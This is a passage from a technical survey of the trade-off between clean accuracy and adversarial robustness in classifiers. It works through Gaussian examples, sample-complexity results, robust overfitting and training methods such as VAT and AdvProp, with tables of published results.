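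Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little connection to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less informative pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in linear models, but they may not carry over to deep networks, which combine pixels into features of their own.

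### A Gaussian example in full

We can calculate both optima exactly for a distribution whose features are all normally distributed. Suppose the two classes are equally likely and each input has 101 independent features with variance 1. The first feature has mean y, and the other 100 have mean 0.2y. The attacker may change each feature by up to ε = 0.25.

For a linear rule with weights w, the output margin has mean w·μ, where μ is the vector (1, 0.2, …, 0.2), and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. An attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t gives

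$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

The most accurate rule uses w = μ. Its average margin is 1² + 100 × 0.2² = 5 and its standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.236, so its clean accuracy is Φ(2.236) = 98.7%. The weights add up to 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21, so the attack lowers the average margin by 0.25 × 21 = 5.25, to −0.25. Robust accuracy is therefore Φ(−0.25/2.236) = Φ(−0.112), or about 46%.

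*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) showed that the most robust linear rule shrinks each mean towards zero by ε and drops any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. Here the first weight becomes 0.75 and the other 100 become zero. This rule has a clean accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%, a loss of 14.6 percentage points, and a robust accuracy of Φ(0.75) = 77.3%, a gain of about 32 points.

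A non-linear classifier cannot do better under attack. The attacker can subtract 0.2y from each weak feature and 0.25y from the first without knowing anything about the classifier. The weak features then have the same distribution in both classes, so they carry no information about the class. The first feature has mean 0.75y, and the best guess from it is right 77.3% of the time. Predicting the sign of the first feature is the only way to reach 77.3%, so every classifier with the best accuracy under attack has a clean accuracy of 84.1%.

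The cost depends heavily on the budget.

| ε | Most accurate rule, under attack | Robust optimum, clean | Robust optimum, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.15 | 79.6% | 97.0% | 83.8% |
| 0.20 | 64.0% | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.25 | 45.5% | 84.1% | 77.3% |

At ε = 0.10, the weak features still carry information after the attack, and the robust classifier loses only 0.3 points of clean accuracy. Most of the loss appears between ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.20, as the attack becomes strong enough to erase these features.

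### Norms, class frequencies and variances

For the same data, accuracy and robustness do not conflict under ℓ2 attacks. Dobriban and colleagues proved that when two Gaussian classes are equally likely and every feature has the same variance, an ℓ2 attacker in effect multiplies all the means by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂. The features' relative weights therefore do not change, so the Bayes classifier is also an optimal robust classifier for any attack budget ε below ‖μ‖₂.

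Clean and robust accuracy conflict again when the classes are unequally frequent. Suppose there is one feature with mean ±1, 20% of inputs are positive and ε = 0.5. The Bayes classifier predicts positive above 0.69, while the optimal robust classifier predicts positive above 1.39. The robust threshold is higher because an attack brings the classes closer together, which makes the feature less informative and gives the class frequencies more weight. Moving from the Bayes classifier to the robust one lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. The loss in clean accuracy falls on the rare positive class, where the share of clean inputs classified correctly drops from 62% to 35%. Dobriban and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind minimises both clean and robust error in this setting.

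With three Gaussian classes in a row, they found that the best robust rule of a simple form can ignore the middle class entirely if that class is rare enough. A slight change in the class frequencies can make that class's region suddenly appear or disappear, much as the island did in the previous section.

Unequal variances also create a conflict under ℓ2 attacks, even when the classes are equally likely. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved this for linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind current language models. The model reads a list of labelled examples and then classifies a new input without changing its weights. Each task has two equally likely Gaussian classes, and a random rotation makes the tasks differ. The attacker alters only the new input.

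For a single known task with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ, and the most robust are

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The parameter τ rises from zero as the budget grows and acts as a ridge penalty, which limits the weight on features with low variance.

For example, one feature might have a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule that is most accurate on clean data gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first. Its accuracy is 98.7% on clean data and 67.2% under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.2. The rule that is most accurate under this attack gives the second feature only about twice the weight of the first, and its accuracy is 91.8% on clean data and 82.5% under attack.

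Kumano's theorem covers the limit of infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task. If the class means differ along directions with at least two different variances, adversarial training with any positive budget smaller than ‖μ‖₂ leaves clean error above the minimum by a fixed amount. If all those variances are equal, adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy. The theorem also requires enough layers, a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, and training that reaches the global minimum.

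Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class problems from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. The theorem does not cover these networks, and their training data were finite, so the drop in clean accuracy may have other causes.

### Are the classes in image datasets far enough apart?

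Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image classification does not have this kind of overlap. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances in four datasets, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes), they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

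| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Yang and colleagues found that every distance they measured between images from different classes is more than twice the usual attack budget. They proved that if all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for any budget below r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest class. An attack smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. Dividing the distances by r gives class scores with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, so the classifier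 is also smooth. They concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and not from the task.

The proof is sound, but it requires separation between all possible inputs, and the measurements cover only samples. Samples from the Gaussian example would also appear well separated. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, half from each class, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be about 2 apart, or eight times the budget of 0.25 (the ratio for CIFAR-10 is about seven). Some function would therefore classify the whole sample correctly under attack, yet no classifier could exceed 77.3% on new inputs. Samples with many features are normally far apart, because a large difference in any one feature makes the ℓ∞ distance large.

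Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution. They take the test-set distances as evidence that close pairs are at least rare. Concluding that the conflict also disappears for new images requires assuming that the samples represent everything the classes can contain.

They also replied to Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem needs a budget of at least 2η, by pointing out that usual budgets are far smaller than the distances between images. But η describes the average of one weak feature, so a budget that is small compared with the distance between two images can still be large compared with the difference between a pixel's class averages.

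### Does the conflict belong to simple classifiers?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumed that accurate and robust classifiers exist because people appear to classify images robustly. If so, robust networks could be losing accuracy because current networks are too simple to represent such a classifier.

In Nakkiran's main example, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise, and the attacker may change each by 0.5. With n = 10,000, the sum of the features has mean 200y and a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. The attacker can move the sum by 5,000, which reduces the accuracy of this rule to practically zero. Rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding makes the rule non-linear and undoes the attack, so robust accuracy is also about 97.7%.

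Linear rules that simply add up a chosen set of features cannot avoid the conflict. Nakkiran proved that for a given budget between 0.01 and 1, all of them satisfy

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some constant γ that does not depend on the number of features. Adding more features makes a rule more accurate on clean inputs and more exposed to attack.

Nakkiran's other example shows that a robust classifier can need far more extra processing than rounding. Each input contains a string of bits and one extra number of size 0 or ε, which gives the label. A simple classifier can read this number and be right every time. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the bits, and Nakkiran chose a label function for which this takes exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests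 a milder version that is hard only for networks of a limited size.

These examples prove that using too simple a classifier can cause the trade-off, but not that it does so for images. A more complex classifier would not help in the Gaussian example, where the attack erases the information itself. Nakkiran's explanation therefore depends on the assumption that people are both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues question that assumption because people make many mistakes on image benchmarks and networks outperform them on some tasks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

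Morris and colleagues also attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to restricted sets of classifiers, because they derive a bound showing that the robust boundary stays close to the Bayes boundary when the classifier can use any decision region and the perturbation budget is small.

### Does the definition of robust error create the conflict?

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) traced part of the conflict to the training loss. The usual loss compares the model's prediction at the altered input x′ with the true label probabilities at the original input x. It therefore penalises even a perfect model whenever the true probabilities change between x and x′.

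Suppose the true probability of class A is 0.6 at x and 0.8 at x′. A model that correctly outputs 0.8 at x′ has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.105 from the probabilities at x. It can avoid this penalty only by being wrong at x′. The usual loss therefore favours a function that is smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues proposed SCORE, the self-consistent robust error, which compares the model with the true probabilities at x′:

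$$\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(y\mid x')\,\big\|\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x')\big)$$

The true probabilities make SCORE zero, so they minimise both SCORE and the ordinary clean loss. In a one-dimensional simulation with 60,000 training pairs, a small network trained with SCORE came close to the true curve, while training with the usual robust loss gave a visibly different curve.

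The simulation used the true probabilities, which are unknown for real images. Pang and colleagues proved that if a distance replaces the divergence, SCORE and the usual robust loss differ by at most a constant that measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Plain distances worked poorly in training, so the researchers used squared error. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, this change and a limit on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 49%. With ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Training without attacks reaches about 95% with this type of network, so the two changes recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

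The argument is also less useful for resolving the conflict in accuracy than the conflict in the loss. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same everywhere within the budget, even if its probability changes. Under that assumption, the Bayes classifier also maximises the standard measure of robust accuracy. The assumption fails for the stripes and the Gaussian example, where an attack can move an input to a point where the other class is more likely.

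Applying SCORE's principle to accuracy in those cases would mean judging the classifier by the most likely label at x′. The Bayes classifier in the Gaussian example would then have zero robust error at any attack budget, even though an attack still reduces its accuracy on the original labels to 46%. For a defence against attacks, the original label is usually what matters, because altering a photograph does not change the object in it.

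Pang and colleagues expect some trade-off to remain in practice even with SCORE, because real training sets are too small to determine the true label probabilities.

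## Limited data and limited model size

Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training may not find it if there are too few examples or the network is too small, and clean accuracy can fall as a result. This loss should shrink as datasets and networks grow, unlike the conflicts in the previous section, which persist with unlimited data.

### How many examples robustness needs

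In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two equally likely Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means θ\* and −θ\*. The vector θ\* has length √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example (x, y) is then enough to build a linear classifier, with weights yx, whose error on clean inputs is at most 1% with high probability.

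Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks requires more examples. Averaging yx over about ε²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1% for attack budgets ε up to 1/4. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to random guessing.

For example, take a million features, with every entry of θ\* equal to 1 or −1, σ = 15.8 and ε = 0.25. The averaging rule then gives:

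| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | about 42% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Each learned weight is the true weight plus noise. On a clean input, the noise mostly cancels across the million features. The attack lowers the output margin by ε‖w‖₁, where the noise can't cancel because the norm sums absolute values. With one example, the weights have an average magnitude of 12.6, so the attack lowers the margin by 3.16 per feature, compared with an average clean margin of 1. With 20 examples, the reduction is 0.73. The true weights would withstand this attack almost perfectly, so the failure comes entirely from a lack of data.

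The proof of the lower bound uses one perturbation for each class. With few training examples, the best estimate of θ\* has no entry larger than ε, so the attacker can subtract this estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training data.

The extra data requirement depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also considered features that are always +1 or −1. Linear learners again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy, but if the features are rounded first, as in Nakkiran's construction, one training example is enough for any budget below 1. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

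### Correct labels that raise clean error

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is about robust accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that a shortage of data can also make robustly trained models worse on clean inputs. In the paper's linear regression, the true function has zero clean error and zero robust error, and every altered input comes with its correct target.

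In a small example, the true linear function has weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training input, (0, 0, 1), has target 1. Many weight vectors fit it exactly, and the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0, 0, 1). An attacker moves the input to (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The true function still gives 1, but the fitted one gives 0.9. Adding the altered input with its correct target to the training data forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the minimum-norm solution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further away.

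Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1, 10 and 1. The clean error is then (w₁ − 1)² + 10w₂² + (w₃ − 1)², and adding the extra point raises it from 1 to 2.75. If the second feature also had a mean square of 1, the extra point would lower the error from 1 to 0.5. In this example, the extra point increases the error whenever the second feature's mean square is more than three times the first's.

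The general result splits the ordinary model's error into v, the part of the true weights that the extra data newly fit, and u, the part still missing afterwards. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the inputs,

$$\text{ordinary clean error}-\text{augmented clean error}\;=\;v^{\top}\Sigma v+2u^{\top}\Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit of fitting more directions and is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and u = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the first term is 2.75 and the second is −4.5.

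The harm arises because minimum-norm fitting treats all directions alike, whereas the clean error counts some much more than others. It disappears if Σ is the identity matrix or if the training data determine every weight. In this example, adding a second altered input, (0, 0.1, 1) with target 1, would recover the true weights exactly.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, contains a curved version of the example. The true function is a staircase, and most inputs lie at the centres of the steps, on a straight line. With 40 examples, ordinary training fits roughly that line, which also predicts the steps it has not seen. Robust training makes the function flat around each example and extrapolates badly. With 25,000 examples, robust training has the lower clean error. The loss is convex in both cases, so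 difficulty finding the minimum can't explain the result.

### CIFAR-10 and unlabelled images

Raghunathan and colleagues then trained networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Every network classified all its clean training images correctly, so the gap came from generalisation, not an inability to fit. The group expected the gap to close with enough data, but this is a long extrapolation from 50,000 images and from budgets at most half the usual 8/255. The trend also didn't hold for very small training sets. With about 100 images, adversarial training sometimes gave slightly better clean accuracy than ordinary training.

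More data need not mean more labels. Robust self-training, which Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, developed, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network robustly on both sets.

In the regression example, the corresponding method keeps the constraints from the altered input but chooses the weights whose predictions on unlabelled data are closest to the ordinary model's. The resulting weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), with a clean error of 0.09, lower than either earlier solution. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled data, the method's clean error never exceeds the ordinary model's and its robust error equals its clean error.

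The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 are less complete. The last three rows use the same 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

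Robust self-training recovered more than half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost. But the extra images also improve ordinary training, which is still 4.6 points more accurate when it uses them. Either 500,000 images are too few to close this gap, or part of the loss at this budget has another cause.

Labels for the extra data seem to matter little. When Carmon and colleagues replaced the predicted labels of 531,000 extra SVHN images with the true ones, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain this by splitting robust error, much as TRADES does, into the clean error, which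 requires labels, and a term that does not.

Poor generalisation also fits a result from Yang and colleagues. They obtained better generalisation when they combined robust training with dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training.

With very little data, adversarial training can even reduce the robustness it is meant to improve. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) tested attacks such as motion blur and changes in lighting on photographs of birds. With 20 or 50 training images, larger perturbation budgets during training raised the robust error, but adversarial training helped when there were more images.

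### When more data widens the gap

More data brings adversarial training closer to the robust optimum. The effect on clean accuracy depends on how accurate that optimum is on clean data. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) solved a simple case exactly in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. In their setup, each feature has mean μy and standard deviation σ, the loss is the negative of the output margin, and the absolute value of each weight is at most W.

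With one feature, let a be the average of yx over n training examples. The robust solution sets the weight to W if a is above ε, to −W if a is below −ε, and to zero otherwise. The expected clean margin, as a share of the largest possible, is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)$$

For μ = 1 and σ = 2, this gives:

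| Examples | Ordinary training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At ε = 0.5, both methods approach the same weight as data increase, but ordinary training gets there with less data, so the gap between them widens before it narrows. At ε = 1.5, the attack can reverse the feature's average, so the best robust weight is zero. With more data, robust training settles on zero more reliably, and the gap keeps growing. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) had already proved that additional data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

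Min and colleagues also report a middle regime, for budgets just below μ, in which the clean loss falls, rises and then falls again as the amount of data grows. The formula above does not produce this pattern, because both of its terms improve as n grows for every ε below μ. This part of their theorem is therefore doubtful.

Their second model counts mistakes directly. There are N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and the classifier chooses a threshold height for each column. If the training data do not determine a column's threshold, the classifier uses zero, which classifies both points correctly. When ε is above 2μ, protecting a positive training point moves the threshold below the negative point in the same column, and protecting a negative training point moves it above the positive one. Clean accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 50% in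 every column with training data. With 100 columns, expected accuracy is 95% after 10 examples and 68% after 100. Accuracy does fall as data are added, but it starts at 100% only because the default threshold happens to be correct.

For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, Javanmard and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated both errors exactly when the numbers of examples and weights grow in proportion. If s² is the clean squared error on new inputs, the robust error under ℓ2 attacks is

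$$s^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,s\,\|w\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

As the number of examples per weight rises, adversarial training approaches the best combinations of clean and robust error that unlimited data allow, but reducing one error still increases the other. For true weights of length 1, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the most robust solution shrinks the weights to 73% of their true size. This lowers the robust error from 0.90 to 0.79 and raises the clean error from 0.25 to 0.32.

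### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while the robust loss on training images keeps decreasing. They called this robust overfitting. Singla and colleagues measured it with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255 by comparing the checkpoint that did best on held-out images with the final network.

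| Dataset | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, final | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 49.3% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% | 51.6% |

Clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy fell, so stopping early to protect robustness means giving up some clean accuracy. The published trade-off therefore depends partly on which checkpoint a team reports.

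The damage from longer training shows that adversarial training does not control overfitting by itself. As with gradient penalties, its effect carries over only partly from the training images to new ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 45.8% on test images. Adversarially trained linear regression behaves similarly below its threshold budget, where it fits every noisy target exactly. Rice and colleagues also tried ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties and data augmentation, but none worked better than early stopping.

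### Hard examples

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) traced the decline to fitting the most difficult training examples. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to climb and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed.

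Removing images from the training set gave more direct evidence.

| Training set | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hard images raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, which suggests that the network learns fragile features from them. Results from training on only the 10,000 hardest images support this. Ordinary training reached 77.6% clean accuracy, nearly as high as with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same hard images reached 19.9% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy of 8.7% was worse than guessing.

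Lee and colleagues also infer memorisation from a test on the 5,000 hardest images, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Networks had almost no robust accuracy on these images when trained without them and up to 100% when trained with them. Lee and colleagues had selected the images because networks get them wrong, so the failure on them when held out is partly a result of the selection.

In Lee and colleagues' theoretical model, normal examples have one strong feature and many weak ones, much as in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. A hard example lacks the strong feature but has a memorisation feature, which is strong during training and weak on new data. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and divides the weight between the strong feature and the memorisation feature, according to the numbers of normal and hard examples. Lee and colleagues prove that adding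 hard examples lowers clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples. On hard test examples, it raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy.

The theorem requires a classifier with a non-zero intercept. The memorisation feature is zero in normal examples, so without an intercept the prediction depends only on the sign of the strong feature, and the size of its weight has no effect. The two classes mirror each other in this model, so the best intercept is zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

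The remedy is a form of label smoothing, which trains the network to give the labelled class a probability somewhat below 1. Lee and colleagues leave the target at 1 for the easiest image and lower it as difficulty increases. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% with adversarial training and from 54.1% to 55.2% with TRADES, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Pruning the hardest tenth of the images helped less and reduced clean accuracy more. Smoothing all labels equally, by the same average amount, barely changed robust accuracy. Some of the robustness lost to overfitting can therefore be recovered without new data and with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

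### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n labelled points. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n times d parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs. For a model with p parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, their law is

$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

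The law has several conditions:

- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise level allows the true function to.
- The inputs, scaled to a typical length of 1, satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
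- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and these are not astronomically large. Otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could encode all the labels.

The proof is a counting argument. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on inputs of high dimension d, so its chance of matching the noise in n labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L².

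CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A commonly used Wide ResNet has 36.5 million parameters, which gives a bound of about 2. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images at 224 by 224 pixels, nd is about 190 billion. These figures are probably too high, because natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

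For a two-layer network with k hidden units, p is about kd and the bound becomes √(n/k). Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured this bound. The theorem proves it only when the weights are at most polynomially large.

The law gives a condition that is necessary for smoothness but does not guarantee robustness. A large Lipschitz constant means that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any image. The bound also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, which is another reason early stopping can help.

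In experiments, model size affects robustness but is not the only factor. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, varied the depth and width of networks on CIFAR-10 and found that larger versions of a design were more accurate on both clean and attacked images. But VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which have very different capacities, had almost the same best accuracy under attack.

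## When training on perturbed inputs raises clean accuracy

A network that overfits can benefit from any penalty that smooths it, and in some experiments training on perturbed inputs lowers clean error. Goodfellow and colleagues reported this effect when they introduced FGSM, and other researchers later built methods mainly to improve clean accuracy.

### Handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with dropout on MNIST, using a loss that weighted clean images and FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 equally. Adversarial training lowered clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images and could be due to chance alone.

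They then widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. With ordinary training, the wider network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error was 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in a fifth, an average of 0.782%. They did not tune the equal weighting, but they changed the stopping rule to end training when the error on attacked validation images stopped falling. The smaller network's 0.94% is the fairer baseline, because someone who wanted low clean error without adversarial training would have kept that network. Against that baseline, the gain is about 0.16 points, some of which may come from the new stopping rule.

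### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced the true label in the attack with the network's own prediction. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) minimises

$$L(x,y)+\alpha\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x)\,\big\|\,p(x+r)\big)$$

where p̂(x) is the current prediction at the clean input. The penalty is almost the same as the one TRADES later used for robustness, and it too works on unlabelled images. VAT treats p̂(x) as a constant when it updates the weights, so the update lowers the penalty by changing the prediction at the altered input. It therefore avoids the direct pressure towards less confident clean predictions that Kim and colleagues found in TRADES.

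As in TRADES, the divergence has zero gradient at r = 0, so an FGSM step has no direction to follow. For small r, the divergence is about ½rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives with respect to r. The worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, and VAT looks for it with one round of the power method:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the input by 10⁻⁶ along d and compute the gradient of the divergence, which is proportional to Hd.
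3. Rescale this gradient to length ε and add it to the input.
4. Update the weights on the clean loss plus α times the divergence at the new point.

Miyato and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help on CIFAR-10. Training takes about three times as much computation as usual.

The table gives clean error. Random perturbations have a fixed length, like VAT's, but point in a random direction.

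| Training | MNIST, all labels | MNIST, 100 labels | CIFAR-10, all labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1.11% | – | 6.67% | – |
| Random perturbation | 0.84% | 6.81% | 6.30% | 18.56% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 0.71% | – | – | – |
| VAT | 0.64% | 1.36% | 5.81% | 14.87% |

VAT's advantage over random perturbations is much larger when labels are scarce. Its error with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels fell to 10.55% when it was used with a larger network, shifted and mirrored training images, and an extra term that favours confident predictions.

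A random direction also makes the weight updates noisier, which might have explained its worse results. To check this on MNIST, the team averaged the updates over nine random perturbations and tuned the penalty weight. VAT still did better, so the choice of direction matters even apart from this noise.

### Perturbing hidden layers

An attack can also alter the values inside a network. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, stored the gradients at each hidden layer from one batch and used their signs to perturb the same layers on the next. The method needs no extra pass through the network. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a small two-layer network reached 43.3% clean accuracy, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training and 40.5% for FGSM training.

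The singular values of the Jacobian suggest a reason. FGSM training shrank the network's response in every direction, while the layerwise method mainly shrank it where it was already weak, which leaves more of the useful variation intact. The test used tanh units, whose outputs are bounded. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that hidden values grew very large in networks with unbounded units, which makes a perturbation of fixed size harmless.

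### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Clean accuracy was harder to raise on large photograph collections such as ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues had lost some by mixing clean and attacked images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) blamed batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. If attacked images produce features with different statistics from clean ones, a shared mean and standard deviation suit neither group.

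Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked images. Both kinds of image use the same weights everywhere else, and training minimises the sum of their losses. At test time the network uses only the main set. The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images after training with attacks of 4/255. The EfficientNets are numbered by size, from B0 to B7.

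| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-200 | EfficientNet-B3 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.7% | 79.3% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Mixed, shared normalisation | 73.5% | 77.9% | about 81.3% | 85.1% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 85.2% |

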